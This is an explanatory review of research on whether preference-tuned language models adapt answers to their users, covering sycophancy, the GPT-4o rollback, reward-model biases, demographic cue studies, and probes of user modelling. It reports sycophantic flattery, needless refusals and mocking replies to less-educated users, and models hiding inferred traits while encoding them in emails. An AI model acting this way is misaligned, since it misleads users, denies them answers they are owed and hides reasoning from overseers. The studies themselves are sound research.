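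All this leaves the causal step weakly tested, since comparing stages of training doesn't isolate the raters' preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' analysis of human choices involves no training, but they also ran a controlled experiment with an AI judge in place of people. They trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, on the same prompts and varied only the judge's instructions, which emphasised either a value such as supportiveness or social harmony, or its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the models trained with the value emphasised wrongly agreed with users 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained with its opposite, and the difference was still growing. All 20 pairs differed in the expected direction, but the researchers had picked those 20 values because they seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, and 20 randomly chosen values had effects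 in both directions. The experiment shows that a reward can produce inappropriate agreement as a side effect, in this case a difference of about three percentage points.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI tried something close to reader ratings on a much larger scale. On 24 April 2025 it began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it went beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". By Sunday 27 April the company could see a problem. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

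The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI said this signal was often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. It believed that the changes in the update had together weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A user may well give a thumbs-up to an answer that supports a rash decision, long before finding out how the decision turns out.

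OpenAI's tests did not catch the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none that it required before a launch tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style. In an A/B test, which compares two versions on live traffic, the small number of users who received the update liked it. This test relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it partly measured the same approval that the new reward had trained the model to win, and was very unlikely to reveal the problem. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the favourable results and launched the update.

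The episode is good evidence that users' approval is an unreliable guide to the quality of an answer, but weaker evidence that this approval caused the change in the model's behavior. The same update also altered how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish measurements of how much each change contributed. Memory supplies facts about the user, so a model with better memory could fit its answers to that user more closely even if the reward stayed the same. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

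The episode also doesn't show that the model got better at working out who was asking. Someone who writes "I'm furious with my sister and I'm going to tell her so" has already stated the feeling to validate. A model can learn to endorse whatever the user has just expressed without inferring anything the user left unsaid, and could do it equally well for a child and a doctor.

### How much a known reader is worth

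To measure what tailoring could gain, researchers can find out a person's tastes first and then fit the answers to them. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, assume that people's tastes are mixtures of a few shared ones. The reward for user i is a weighted sum:

> r(user i, prompt, answer) = w₁ᵢ × f₁(prompt, answer) + w₂ᵢ × f₂(prompt, answer) + ...

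The functions f₁, f₂ and so on are the same for everybody, and only the weights differ. One function might score formality, which a lawyer might weight positively and a teenager negatively. Once the system has learned the functions from many users, a new user needs to make only enough choices to set a handful of weights. To reduce the number of choices needed, the system asks the user to choose between the pair of answers for which its prediction is most uncertain. In one experiment, this method took 15 questions to reach an accuracy that required more than 40 randomly chosen questions.

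Twenty-eight volunteers each compared 30 pairs of answers. The first 15 comparisons set the weights used to fit answers to that volunteer. In the other 15, the volunteer chose between GPT-4o's default answer and a fitted version. The fitted answer won 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57.4% to 76.6%. The abstract mentions ten responses per user, but this test used 15. GPT-4o had already been tuned on general human preferences, so a win rate 17 points above an even split suggests that a single default leaves many individual preferences unmet.

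Shenfeld and colleagues learned the functions from simulated users. They gave each user two traits, such as a preference for brief or lengthy answers, and had a language model choose as that user would. When they inspected the learned functions, they found dimensions such as informal versus formal and concise versus elaborate, much like the traits they had built in. These categories are crude, and functions learned from real people might do better. However, the 67% comes from comparing fitted answers with GPT-4o's default, not with answers fitted to another volunteer, so some of the gain could come from changes that most people would like.

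Because the volunteers revealed their tastes by choosing between answers, the 67% estimates how much good information about a reader helps, not how much a model could gain by reading cues in a prompt. A separate test with simulated judges compared written instructions with choices between answers as sources of information. The instructions were ones that participants in PRISM, a project that collected preferences from people around the world, had written for an assistant. Answers that followed them beat untailored answers 62% of the time, while answers fitted to ten choices did so 80% of the time. If the simulation is a fair guide, people describe their own tastes rather badly, so an ordinary question is less likely to reveal those tastes.

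### One style for everyone

Users of these assistants will also have noticed that the answers look alike. Lambert found longer answers, lists and bold headings after preference training. Producing these doesn't require inferring anything about the reader, because a reward model can score them highly for every prompt.

The formula for the best policy also predicts a loss of variety. Suppose a starting model has five equally likely styles for an answer, and one scores 0.5 more than the rest whoever the reader is. At β = 0.25, the trained model would use that style 65% of the time, up from 20%, and two answers to the same question would share a style 45% of the time, also up from 20%. A reader who prefers one of the other four styles would see it much less often. OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that a single default can't capture every preference of 500 million weekly users.

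It is harder to establish whether raters are behind a given habit of style. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, measured two such habits, markdown and em dashes, in twelve tuned models from five companies. Markdown is the notation that produces headings, bullet points and bold text, and many readers treat em dashes as a sign of machine writing. Each model wrote essays on everyday topics, once freely and once with an instruction to use only flowing prose without markdown.

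Em dash rates varied widely between models, from 10.6 per 1,000 words for GPT-4.1 and 9.1 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 1.4 for the later GPT-5.4 and none for two Llama models. Eight published essays by people averaged 3.2, with a range from 0.3 to 17.1, so even the highest model rate was within the human range. The instruction removed almost all the markdown from every model's output. It also cut Claude Opus 4.6's em dash rate to 0.2, but GPT-4.1's fell only to 9.1. In a further test, GPT-4.1 still used 3.9 per 1,000 words when explicitly told not to use em dashes.

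Freeburg argues that models pick up the habit of using dashes from pretraining text, which is full of markdown that uses them to mark boundaries. RLHF then amplifies the habit because raters, who are often technical and educated people, prefer tidy and articulate prose. The second step is a conjecture, because the study contains no ratings. Its one comparison of a base model with its tuned version goes the other way. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B produced four em dashes in about 8,000 words and the tuned version none, while headings, bullets and similar features fell from 28 to 5. Freeburg replies that companies tune in different directions. That would fit the data, but so would differences in example answers or a deliberate decision by the developer, and Freeburg acknowledges that the paper uses "RLHF" as shorthand for all of these. The measurements show that companies' models end up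 with different habits after training on broadly similar text, but they provide little evidence about what raters like.

### What a reward model gives points for

A more direct method is to examine the reward model's scores, as *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) did for two open reward models from OpenAssistant, a volunteer project. Developers trained the first on datasets about language tasks such as summarising, and the second on those plus HH-RLHF, so comparing the two shows what HH-RLHF added.

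GPT-4 Turbo labelled each conversation for 19 features. Two were *target features*, helpfulness and harmlessness, which the developers wanted to reward. The other 17 were *spoiler features*, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, which a reward model might pick up by accident. The researchers then fitted a regression:

> score = prompt effect + sum over features of coefficient × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

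The prompt effect accounts for whatever the two answers to a prompt share. Each coefficient then estimates how many points a feature adds when the other features stay the same.

Training on HH-RLHF raised the coefficient for harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09, on a scale where the second model's scores ran from −8.5 to 6.2, and lowered the coefficient for eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. These changes were mostly what the designers wanted, but eloquence still raised an answer's score by nearly a point regardless of what the answer said. Revel and colleagues also rewrote answers in a more positive tone and found that this often made the reward model disagree more with the human choices.

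Even after training, the second model scored the human's rejected answer higher than the chosen one in 26% of pairs. Faulty labels may be part of the reason. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human's choice in 86% of the pairs that both reward models got right, but in only 34% of those that both got wrong. Some of the human choices in the pairs that both got wrong may have been careless, and others may have reflected unusual tastes.

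These coefficients are averages over all prompts, which makes them good for finding a house style and poor for finding adaptation. Imagine that eloquence adds a point when the prompt sounds like an expert's and costs a point when it sounds like a novice's. If the two kinds of prompt were equally common, the regression would give eloquence a coefficient of zero, although the reward depended on it every time. To detect this, one would have to add a term for the combination:

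> score = prompt effect + a × eloquent + b × (eloquent and novice-sounding prompt)

In this example, a is 1 and b is −2. A nonzero b would be direct evidence that the reward model rewards fitting the answer to the reader.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues recorded whether each user seemed open to disagreement, and found that human raters preferred agreeable answers more strongly when the user did not seem open to it. This difference could partly reflect the different sorts of claims that stubborn users make. Still, it is closer to the general claim about audience adaptation than a simple preference for agreement would be, because the raters' preferences depended on how the user seemed likely to take the answer.

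### A shared style with different content

Evidence of a house style may seem to count against adaptation, but one reward can produce both. Suppose the score is the sum of a part that depends only on the answer's style and a part that depends on how well its content fits the prompt:

> r(prompt, answer) = style(answer) + fit(prompt, answer)

The exponential in the formula for the best policy turns this sum into a product, so each part of the score affects the answer independently. Say bullet points add 1 to the score for every reader, and plain content scores 1.05 more than technical content when the prompt sounds like a novice's and 1.05 less when it sounds like an expert's. If all four combinations start out equally likely and β is 0.25, the model uses bullet points 98% of the time for every reader. It uses plain content 98.5% of the time for readers who sound like novices and 1.5% of the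 time for those who sound like experts. The child and the doctor who asked about vaccines would both get a bulleted list, but the child's would be about harmless bits of germ and the doctor's about memory B cells.

In this example, two answers to the child's question have a 50% chance of matching in content before training, and so do an answer to the child and one to the doctor. After training, two answers to the child match 97% of the time, while an answer to the child and one to the doctor match 3% of the time. A researcher would therefore find that RLHF had made the model more uniform if they sampled many answers to one prompt, but more adaptable if they compared answers to different readers.

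A model's agreement can also vary while its style stays constant. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 tuned models a message designed to invite inappropriate agreement, with or without a one-paragraph profile of the invented user who had supposedly sent it. The right profile raised inappropriate agreement in every model, by 7 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile made little difference, so the effect depended on the match between profile and message. In Freeburg's essays, GPT-4o Mini used 4.2 em dashes per 1,000 words with and without the instruction to avoid markdown. A model can evidently keep its punctuation steady under one change of prompt and become much more agreeable under another, but Freeburg didn't vary the reader, and nobody has yet measured both habits in the same answers.

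## How tuned models change their answers with the user

Much of the evidence on whether models adapt to their audience comes from experiments that keep the question fixed, vary a cue and compare the answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did this with user profiles.

### Keeping the question fixed

Suppose one prompt reads "I'm eight. How do vaccines work?" and another reads "I'm a doctor. How do vaccines work?" Models usually choose their words partly at random, so two answers to the same prompt will differ anyway. Researchers therefore use many questions, or ask one question many times, and compare how often the answers have some feature, such as a correct choice or a refusal:

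> effect of the cue = share of answers with the feature under cue A − share under cue B

Chance can easily look like a small effect. If a model answers 1,000 questions under each cue and gets about 90% right, the difference between the two accuracies has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so a two-point gap could well be chance. A third set of prompts with no cue also helps, because a gap between the child and doctor cues could mean that the model did worse with the child cue or better with the doctor cue.

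The kind of cue determines how much the model must infer. If the prompt states a trait, like the age above, the model has nothing to infer. A stereotyped hint, such as a mention of a favourite cartoon, requires the model to connect a topic with a kind of person. Writing style alone is the most demanding test, because the model can use only spelling and phrasing. It is also the most relevant to author inference, since an anonymous letter rarely gives the writer's age.

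The user's writing style is the hardest cue to isolate, because rewording a question can change its meaning. Of "How does a shot stop me getting sick?" and "by what mechanism does vaccination confer durable immunity?", only the second is about lasting protection, so a model could answer each well with no idea who was asking. One solution is to vary the style of earlier messages and end with an identical question, but the topics of those earlier messages could also affect the answer.

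Most of the studies below tested only finished models, so they can show that models adapt their answers to the user, but not which stage of training causes this.

### Reading level, vocabulary and tone

The clearest changes in style follow a stated trait. *The Biased Oracle* (2025) examined how two models, one of them Claude, explained medical diagnoses to different patients. It scored the explanations with five readability formulas, including the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which estimates the US school grade a reader needs:

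> grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Both models wrote more complex text for patients with more education. Claude adapted more strongly, and wrote at about grade 6.8 for people with a high school education or less. For comparison, "The shot shows your body a harmless bit of the germ" scores at grade 2.6, and "Vaccination induces long-lived plasma cells and memory B cells" at grade 11.5. The text was simplest for minors, most complex for young adults, and then became simpler again with age. It hardly changed with the patient's gender or region, which suggests that the models weren't reacting to just any personal detail.

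These readability formulas can't distinguish simpler wording from missing content. "The shot is good for you" scores below grade zero but doesn't include a reason. An older patient who gets a text that scores as easier may be getting the same facts in shorter sentences, or fewer facts.

A stated trait can also have very little effect. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) told the December 2022 version of ChatGPT that it was talking to a speaker of British or American English. The speaker then gave a definition, and ChatGPT had to supply the word. For a home on one floor of a larger building, for example, the word should be "flat" for a Briton and "apartment" for an American. ChatGPT defaulted to American words for both groups, using them 93% of the time with Americans and 91% of the time with Britons. The difference was statistically significant and in the expected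 direction.

Other researchers have measured whether models pick up a speaker's style without any description of the speaker. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, took dialogues from film scripts, radio interviews and a collection about daily life, and had a model take over one speaker's part from the sixth turn. They used sixteen models, covering four sizes each of Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3 in both base and tuned versions. For features such as length, they scored the match between a reply and the turn before it as

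> match = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

where a and b are the two values. A 10-word turn followed by a 15-word reply scores 0.8. They compared each model's score with that of the person's original reply and that of a random line from the same collection.

In 81% of the 48 combinations of model and collection, the models matched the other speaker in length significantly better than random lines did, and in 85% they reused significantly more of the other speaker's words. They often adapted more than people did, matching length more closely than the human replies in 62.5% of cases and reusing more words in 79%. Tuned models generally matched the other speaker less than base models did. Part of the reason may be that tuned models have a style of their own, since the largest tuned Gemma model used more conjunctions than the human speaker in 47% of its turns.

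This probably doesn't count as fitting an answer to a reader. The models were continuing someone else's conversation, and on most measures their replies were more like the earlier lines of the speaker they had replaced than those of the other speaker, which looks like staying in character. The human replies showed the same pattern. Blevins and colleagues suspect that the matching comes from pretraining on documents with a consistent style, and they point out that people often use chatbots for a different purpose, to look for information. An assistant that answers a 12-word question in 300 words scores 0.08 for similarity in length, whoever is asking.

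*LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner* (2025) studied sentence structure in conversations between two model agents, each told to write in a style such as "poetic and evocative" or "hesitant and unsure". According to Blevins and colleagues, it found convergence there too. Because both parties were models with assigned personas to maintain, the study doesn't show how a model would treat a human reader.

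In January 2026 Anthropic estimated how many years of schooling a reader would need to understand users' prompts and Claude's replies. Across countries, the two estimates had a correlation above 0.92, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*. Claude may well be matching its readers, but the subject could also contribute to the correlation, because people who ask about tax law or genetics write harder prompts and need harder answers. Country averages can also exaggerate the relationship between individual prompts and replies. Suppose the averages for prompts and replies rise and fall exactly together, with a standard deviation of one grade, while conversations within each country have a standard deviation of five grades and no link between prompt and reply. The country averages would have a correlation of almost 1, but the individual conversations would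 have a correlation of only 0.04.

### Different content for different people

When a hint relies on a stereotype, the model has to connect it to a group itself. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) built 14,000 conversations from templates such as "I often eat {}, it's my favorite food. What other foods should I try?" They filled the gap with something neutral, such as bread, or something that US stereotypes associate with a group, such as miso soup. The templates stayed the same, so the simulated users differed in what they liked but not in how they wrote. After up to six rounds, they asked questions whose answers might depend on who the user was. They tested tuned versions of three fairly small models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

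The hints significantly changed the answers for some groups and models. For example, after a conversation full of stereotypically Asian interests, the researchers asked Llama for a story about the user attending a festival "from my culture". It wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. The user had never mentioned a culture, so the model guessed one and based the story on it. But the request practically required a guess, and a model could produce the same story just by continuing the conversation's topics. Asking which culture the user meant would have been better.

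The researchers also tested hints that conflicted with what users had said about themselves. For example, some users introduced themselves as men and then talked about interests stereotypically associated with women. For every combination of genders, Gemma became more likely to mention the stereotyped gender, by between 7.8 and 26.3 percentage points. The other two models showed no consistent increase. Gemma's result is hard to defend as helpful personalisation, since users had already stated their gender.

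A model may also assume a certain reader when the prompt has no cues about who is asking. In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave 18 tuned models 212 neutral questions, such as "What should I know before going on a cruise?", and told them to infer the asker's gender, race, wealth, location and education. GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 4 guessed almost every time, while GPT-5 almost always declined. When models guessed, they usually described the asker as male, white, well-off, urban and educated.

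Panda and colleagues tested whether such guesses relate to ordinary answers by having three models answer each question as it stood, then again for a man and for a woman. They converted the answers into numerical representations of meaning and measured the distances between them. On average, the ordinary answer was slightly closer to the version for the gender the model had guessed. The effect sizes (Cohen's d, the difference in averages divided by the spread) ranged from 0.04, which is negligible, to 0.49, which is moderate.

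Panda and colleagues regard this as evidence of silent personalisation. However, if two people type the same neutral question into the same model with no history, the model cannot tell them apart. The experiment can therefore show that a model writes for an assumed reader, but not that it adapts to the actual one. The topic might also explain the result. A question about cybersecurity could lead a model both to guess that the user is male and to write a technical answer, without the guess influencing the answer.

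#### Real people's writing

Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) came closest to testing the effect of writing style alone in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*. They used 8,011 real conversations from PRISM, whose 1,396 participants had given their age, gender, ethnicity and other details. They placed each conversation before each question in a fixed set covering medical symptoms, legal rights, government benefits, politically charged facts and starting salaries. The models, tuned versions of Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B, had to answer yes or no, or give a number for salaries. A doctor checked that the right answer to each medical question didn't depend on the user's demographics.

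For each question, researchers used a statistical model to test whether the answers differed between groups. In some subject areas, the answers to over half the questions differed significantly between Black and white users or between women and men. Llama 3 answered a little under half the medical questions differently for Black and white users, and was more likely to advise Black users to seek medical attention. Older users tended to get more conservative answers to political questions and younger users more liberal ones. The models also recommended higher salaries for women than for men, and lower salaries for non-white applicants than for white ones.

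These percentages count the questions with a detectable difference and don't measure its size. With thousands of conversations, a very small difference can be statistically significant, and about 5% of questions would pass the test by chance. For the medical and legal questions, Kearney and colleagues chose those on which the models were most uncertain, where a small shift is most likely to change the answer. The shifts in a consistent direction that they plot for gender and ethnicity are roughly 0.1 or less in log-odds. A shift of 0.1 would raise a 50% chance of "yes" to 52.5%. No individual user would notice that, though it could matter in a service that advises millions of people.

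The title also claims more than the design can establish. The earlier conversations differ in topic as well as style, and some participants probably stated their religion or age. The conversations also contain replies from 21 models. A model that gives a conservative answer after a long conversation about immigration might be responding to the subject, to the opinions the user expressed, or to an earlier model's replies.

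Researchers can change the dialect of a text while keeping its topic the same. Kearney and colleagues summarise earlier studies that compared African American English with standard American English. Models recommended harsher sentences for defendants whose tweets were in African American English, but a study of recommendations for universities and places to live found no significant difference. The first result shows that models judge writers by their style, which isn't quite the same as adapting to an audience, because the defendants weren't the readers of the answer.

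#### The language of the conversation

Anthropic studied a much larger set of real conversations for *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026. Researchers sampled 309,815 conversations about subjective matters, spread equally over three Claude models and 20 languages. Claude labelled each one for the presence of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, and the researchers reduced the labels to four scales, which together captured 15% of the variation. Languages differed most on the scale from warmth to rigour. Claude's answers were warmest in Hindi and Arabic, with more humour and affirmation, and most rigorous in English and Russian, with more corrections and requests for evidence. Anthropic notes that someone asking about a business plan in Hindi might come away with a better impression of it than someone asking about the same plan in Russian.

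The analysis controlled for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed, but this is a weaker control than asking the same question each time, because two requests for feedback on a business plan can concern plans of very different quality. Claude may also detect warmth more readily in some languages than in others. A model could also write more warmly in Hindi without modelling the reader, if the Hindi text it learned from is warmer. Anthropic doesn't know which properties of the training data are responsible, or how much of the variation is desirable.

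The three models also differed from one another. One of Sonnet 4.6's distinctive habits was mirroring the user's tone and formality, whereas Opus 4.7 more often challenged false assumptions and gave candid criticism. So the amount of adaptation can vary even among models from one company, and Anthropic thinks its choices in character training are likely part of the reason.

### Worse answers for some users

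Changes in quality are easier to judge when the questions have known answers. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B on 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and 1,000 school science questions from SciQ. The researchers put a short biography of the user before each multiple-choice question and varied the user's education, command of English and country. They also included a control with no biography, which was missing from an earlier study that compared only "very educated" and "very uneducated" users. With the control, they could tell whether one group was losing accuracy or the other gaining it.

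On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers than in the control. On SciQ, Claude was clearly less accurate for less educated users, there was only weak evidence that Llama 3 was less accurate for less educated non-native speakers, and GPT-4's small drops could have been due to chance. Overall, accuracy dropped most for less educated non-native speakers. Among highly educated users, country made essentially no difference to the accuracy of GPT-4 or Llama 3. Claude did worse for Iranians, but better than the control for Chinese users and American men.

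Refusals account for part of Claude's problem:

| Model | Refusals with no biography | Refusals for less educated, non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.61% | almost 11% |
| GPT-4 | 0.19% | 0.03% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.95% | 1.83% |

This study counts refusals against accuracy. If Claude were right on 90% of the questions it chose to answer, the extra refusals would reduce its accuracy from about 87% to 80% without any more wrong answers. The refusals still deprive users of useful answers, because Claude correctly answered many of the same questions for other people. In one refusal, Claude wrote that the terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". Poole-Dayan and colleagues found condescending or mocking language in 44% of the replies to less educated users that they examined for this, compared with less than 1% for highly educated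 users.

Some of these replies imitated broken English or a rural dialect. This could be contempt learned from human text, but Claude may also have been continuing in the voice that the biography suggested. The second explanation is more likely because language models wrote most of the biographies, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the biographies exaggerate stereotypes. That may have exaggerated the results too. Few people introduce themselves with a biography before asking a science question, although an assistant with a memory feature could hold similar information about them.

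Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that biased training data may be partly responsible, and that RLHF may be too, because raters who know little about a subject may reward answers that confirm their misconceptions. But such ratings would make answers worse for everyone unless they also depended on who seemed to be asking. The study didn't test either explanation, and pretraining could produce the same pattern if text that follows a clumsy introduction tends to be less accurate.

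All three models are now several generations old, so these figures don't describe current assistants. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment with user profiles is the closest to a more recent check, although it measured agreement, not accuracy on factual questions. It suggests that newer models can still give worse answers because of who seems to be asking, but the size of the effect varied so much between models that one can't assume any particular model shows it.

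### Traits that models use but don't state

Asking a model what it has inferred about a user is unreliable. Neplenbroek and colleagues asked models direct questions, such as "What is my race?", in conversations that contained stereotyped hints. No model named the stereotyped group in more than 2% of its answers, for any group. Yet the same hints affected some of the models' stories and recommendations, and significantly shifted measurements taken from inside the models. They also cite earlier work by Kantharuban and colleagues, in which models personalised their answers but did not report this when asked.

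In the results of Panda and colleagues, GPT-5's refusal to guess is good behaviour when a question contains no evidence about its author. But it doesn't establish that GPT-5 ignores such evidence when writing an ordinary answer, because developers can train a model not to name a user's race without changing anything else it does. Likewise, the models that guessed every time had been told to guess, and might never have taken the user's gender into account otherwise. Adding an instruction to abstain sharply reduced the guesses, but a user who wanted equal treatment would care whether the answers depended on gender.

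In *Synthesis Smuggling*, Galada, Shastri and Ray Choudhury (2026) measured a gap of this kind. In simulated conversations, a user revealed their gender or age group and later asked for an email. Just before that request, the researchers separately asked the model for the user's gender or age group and allowed it to reply "unknown". They then compared how often the model replied correctly with how often they could decode the trait from its email. Each row of the table covers 52 conversations.

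| Model | Trait | Decoded from the email | Stated when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Gender | 43 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Age group | 48 | 37 |
| Llama 3 8B | Gender | 49 | 45 |
| Llama 3 8B | Age group | 50 | 39 |

Galada and colleagues had trained these models to signal the trait in their emails, so the table doesn't measure how often ordinary assistants reveal it. They also caution that models respond differently to a direct question than to a request for an email, so a model's answer may not show what it had inferred while writing. Still, in all 32 conversations where Qwen failed to state the user's gender, it answered "unknown". Its emails revealed the gender in 43 of the 52 conversations, so at least 23 of those "unknown" answers came from conversations where the email had revealed it.

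## Whether models hold an internal picture of the user

Asking a model what it has inferred about a user doesn't give reliable answers, so researchers look for these inferences in its activations, the numbers it computes in a series of layers. In the smallest Llama 3.1 model, which has 8 billion parameters, each layer produces 4,096 activations per token.

### Reading a trait with a probe

A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a property, such as the user's age, from these numbers. To train one that detects children, researchers collect conversations with users whose ages they know, run the model on each, and save the activations from one layer at one position, often the last token. They then fit the classifier to the saved numbers. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

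> P(child | activations) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + ... + b)))

The h's are the activations. Training the probe sets the weights w and the constant b so that the probabilities fit the known ages as well as possible, and leaves the language model unchanged. With only two activations, 2 and −1, weights of 1.5 and 0.5, and a constant of −1, the total would be 1.5, which gives an 82% probability that the user is a child. The researchers then test the probe on conversations that weren't used to train it.

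High probe accuracy shows that the activations contain information about the trait, but it does not show that the model has inferred the trait or uses it. The model computes its activations from the text, so if a child mentions homework, the activations will carry traces of that word, and the probe can learn to associate those traces with children. The model itself may never have connected homework with age, or may have made the connection without using it in the answer.

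The forum post *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* reports that linear probes on Llama 3.2 3B could separate four user age groups. The model's internal representation changed immediately when the conversation introduced a new user of a different age, but the model was poor at acknowledging the user's age or acting on it.

### Steering as a causal test

To find out whether the information affects the answer, researchers can change the activations and see what the model writes. This is called *steering*, and the simplest version adds a fixed list of numbers to the activations:

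> new activations = activations + α × v

Here v is a direction associated with the trait and α is the strength of the change. Researchers can use the probe's weights as v, or the difference between the average activations for two groups of users. Suppose v points from adults towards children. If adding v makes the model explain vaccines in plainer words for the same prompt, then something along that direction can affect the answer.

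Any large enough disturbance will change what a model writes, so a good test compares the effect of v with that of a random direction of the same length. It should also check that steering one trait doesn't change the others. Passing both checks shows only that the direction can change the answer, and the model may not rely on it in ordinary use. A complementary test removes the direction and checks whether a cue in the prompt loses its usual effect.

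The direction may also represent something other than the user. If steering towards "child" makes a model write about playgrounds, the steering might have raised the model's estimate that the user is a child, or it might just have made childhood the topic.

### Four traits in Llama-2-Chat

In a 2024 study, Chen and colleagues probed and steered Llama-2-Chat-13B, a tuned model from Meta. They studied the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat generated the data by playing users with a given trait, in 2,900 to 4,500 conversations per trait.

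Chen and colleagues trained two kinds of probe. "Reading" probes used the activations after an added prompt that asked about the user, while "control" probes used the activations at the end of the user's own message. Both were very accurate. The researchers then used the control probes to move the model's activations towards a different kind of user, which changed its answers.

In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (October 2026) tested how well wording alone predicted the same traits by training a simple classifier on the words, word pairs and short strings of letters in the same conversations. The classifier used no language model, so its accuracy couldn't come from a language model's picture of the user.

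| Trait | Always guessing the commonest group | Wording alone | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25% | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| Gender | 50% | 92% | 94% | 91% |
| Education | 33% | 97% | 96% | 93% |
| Socioeconomic status | 33% | 96% | 97% | 95% |

All four reading probes matched the wording classifier to within the margin of error, and all four control probes scored below it. The classifier did about as well (91–98%) when given only the user's messages, so the cues were in what the simulated users wrote.

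Garg also trained the classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's. Accuracy fell to 88% for age, 76% for gender and 90% for socioeconomic status. Education could not be tested because the released data had no Llama-2-Chat conversations for it. Garg infers that the classifier had partly learned GPT-3.5's style rather than the trait. That is plausible for age and socioeconomic status, but doubtful for gender, because a classifier trained and tested on Llama-2-Chat's conversations scored only 77%. Llama-2-Chat's simulated men and women may have been harder to tell apart.

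Garg concludes that the published accuracies cannot establish that the model has an internal picture of its user, but they don't show that it lacks one either. Even a model with an excellent picture would have to build it from the same wording, so its probes could get the same scores. The wording classifier was already so accurate that the probes could have beaten it by only two to eight percentage points.

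A test that can't be passed from wording alone would provide more convincing evidence. Garg found an example in research on whether models represent truth. A wording classifier trained on statements about which of two numbers is larger scored 49% on statements about Spanish translations, no better than chance. Probes given the same training and test statements scored 97%, so they must have relied on more than surface wording. A similar test for user models might train a probe on conversations in which children talk about school, then test it on conversations in which children talk about something else in different words.

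The reanalysis doesn't refute the steering results, because Garg's method doesn't test whether a model uses the information. If adding a direction changed the answers, it did so regardless of the probe's accuracy. But the reanalysis makes the steering results harder to interpret. If a control probe had learned to detect childish vocabulary, steering with it might make the answers childish without changing any estimate of the user's age. Neplenbroek and colleagues, who object that Chen and colleagues' simulated users mix traits with stereotypes, also steered three newer models using a probe's weights.

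### Reading what the answers assume

A probe trained on users' true traits has another weakness, because the model may have guessed a trait wrong. If the model takes a man for a woman, a probe that correctly reads that guess will count as mistaken. Choi and colleagues therefore look for the model's *revealed belief*, the trait it assumes when it answers. They add a question whose answer depends on the trait, collect several answers, have GPT-4.1-mini judge which value of the trait the model assumed in each, and average the judgements. For example, a model that answers "Where can I renew my driver's license?" with directions to an office in Tokyo has assumed the user lives in Japan.

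They used this idea to build a large training set covering 80 traits, each with 3 to 20 possible values. Each example has a system prompt that discloses a trait, such as exercising a few times a month, and a question whose answer should depend on it, such as how many calories to eat per day. They kept an example only if the model's answers reflected the intended value, and did so more than without the system prompt. The second condition matters because models have defaults, such as assuming that users live in the US. For Llama 3.1 8B, 78,964 of 399,232 examples passed, or about one in five. Some of the rest probably failed because the question was poor, but the low rate also suggests that a model told about a trait often doesn't reflect it in its answers.

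Choi and colleagues used these examples to train a *decoder*, a copy of the language model that takes in activations and answers questions about them in ordinary language. Researchers can ask it "What does the model think the user's nationality is?" without training a new probe for nationality. During training, the decoder received activations only from the user's question, so it couldn't read the trait directly from the system prompt. For one version, they also left six traits, including gender and age group, out of the training data to test whether the decoder could identify traits it hadn't been trained on. It usually identified them about as well as the model did when asked directly, or better.

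The hardest test used real conversations from PRISM. For Llama 3.1 8B, the decoder matched participants' true gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% for asking the model directly. The decoder matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time, more often than a linear probe trained on true gender did. This is consistent with the decoder reading the model's own guesses, including the wrong ones.

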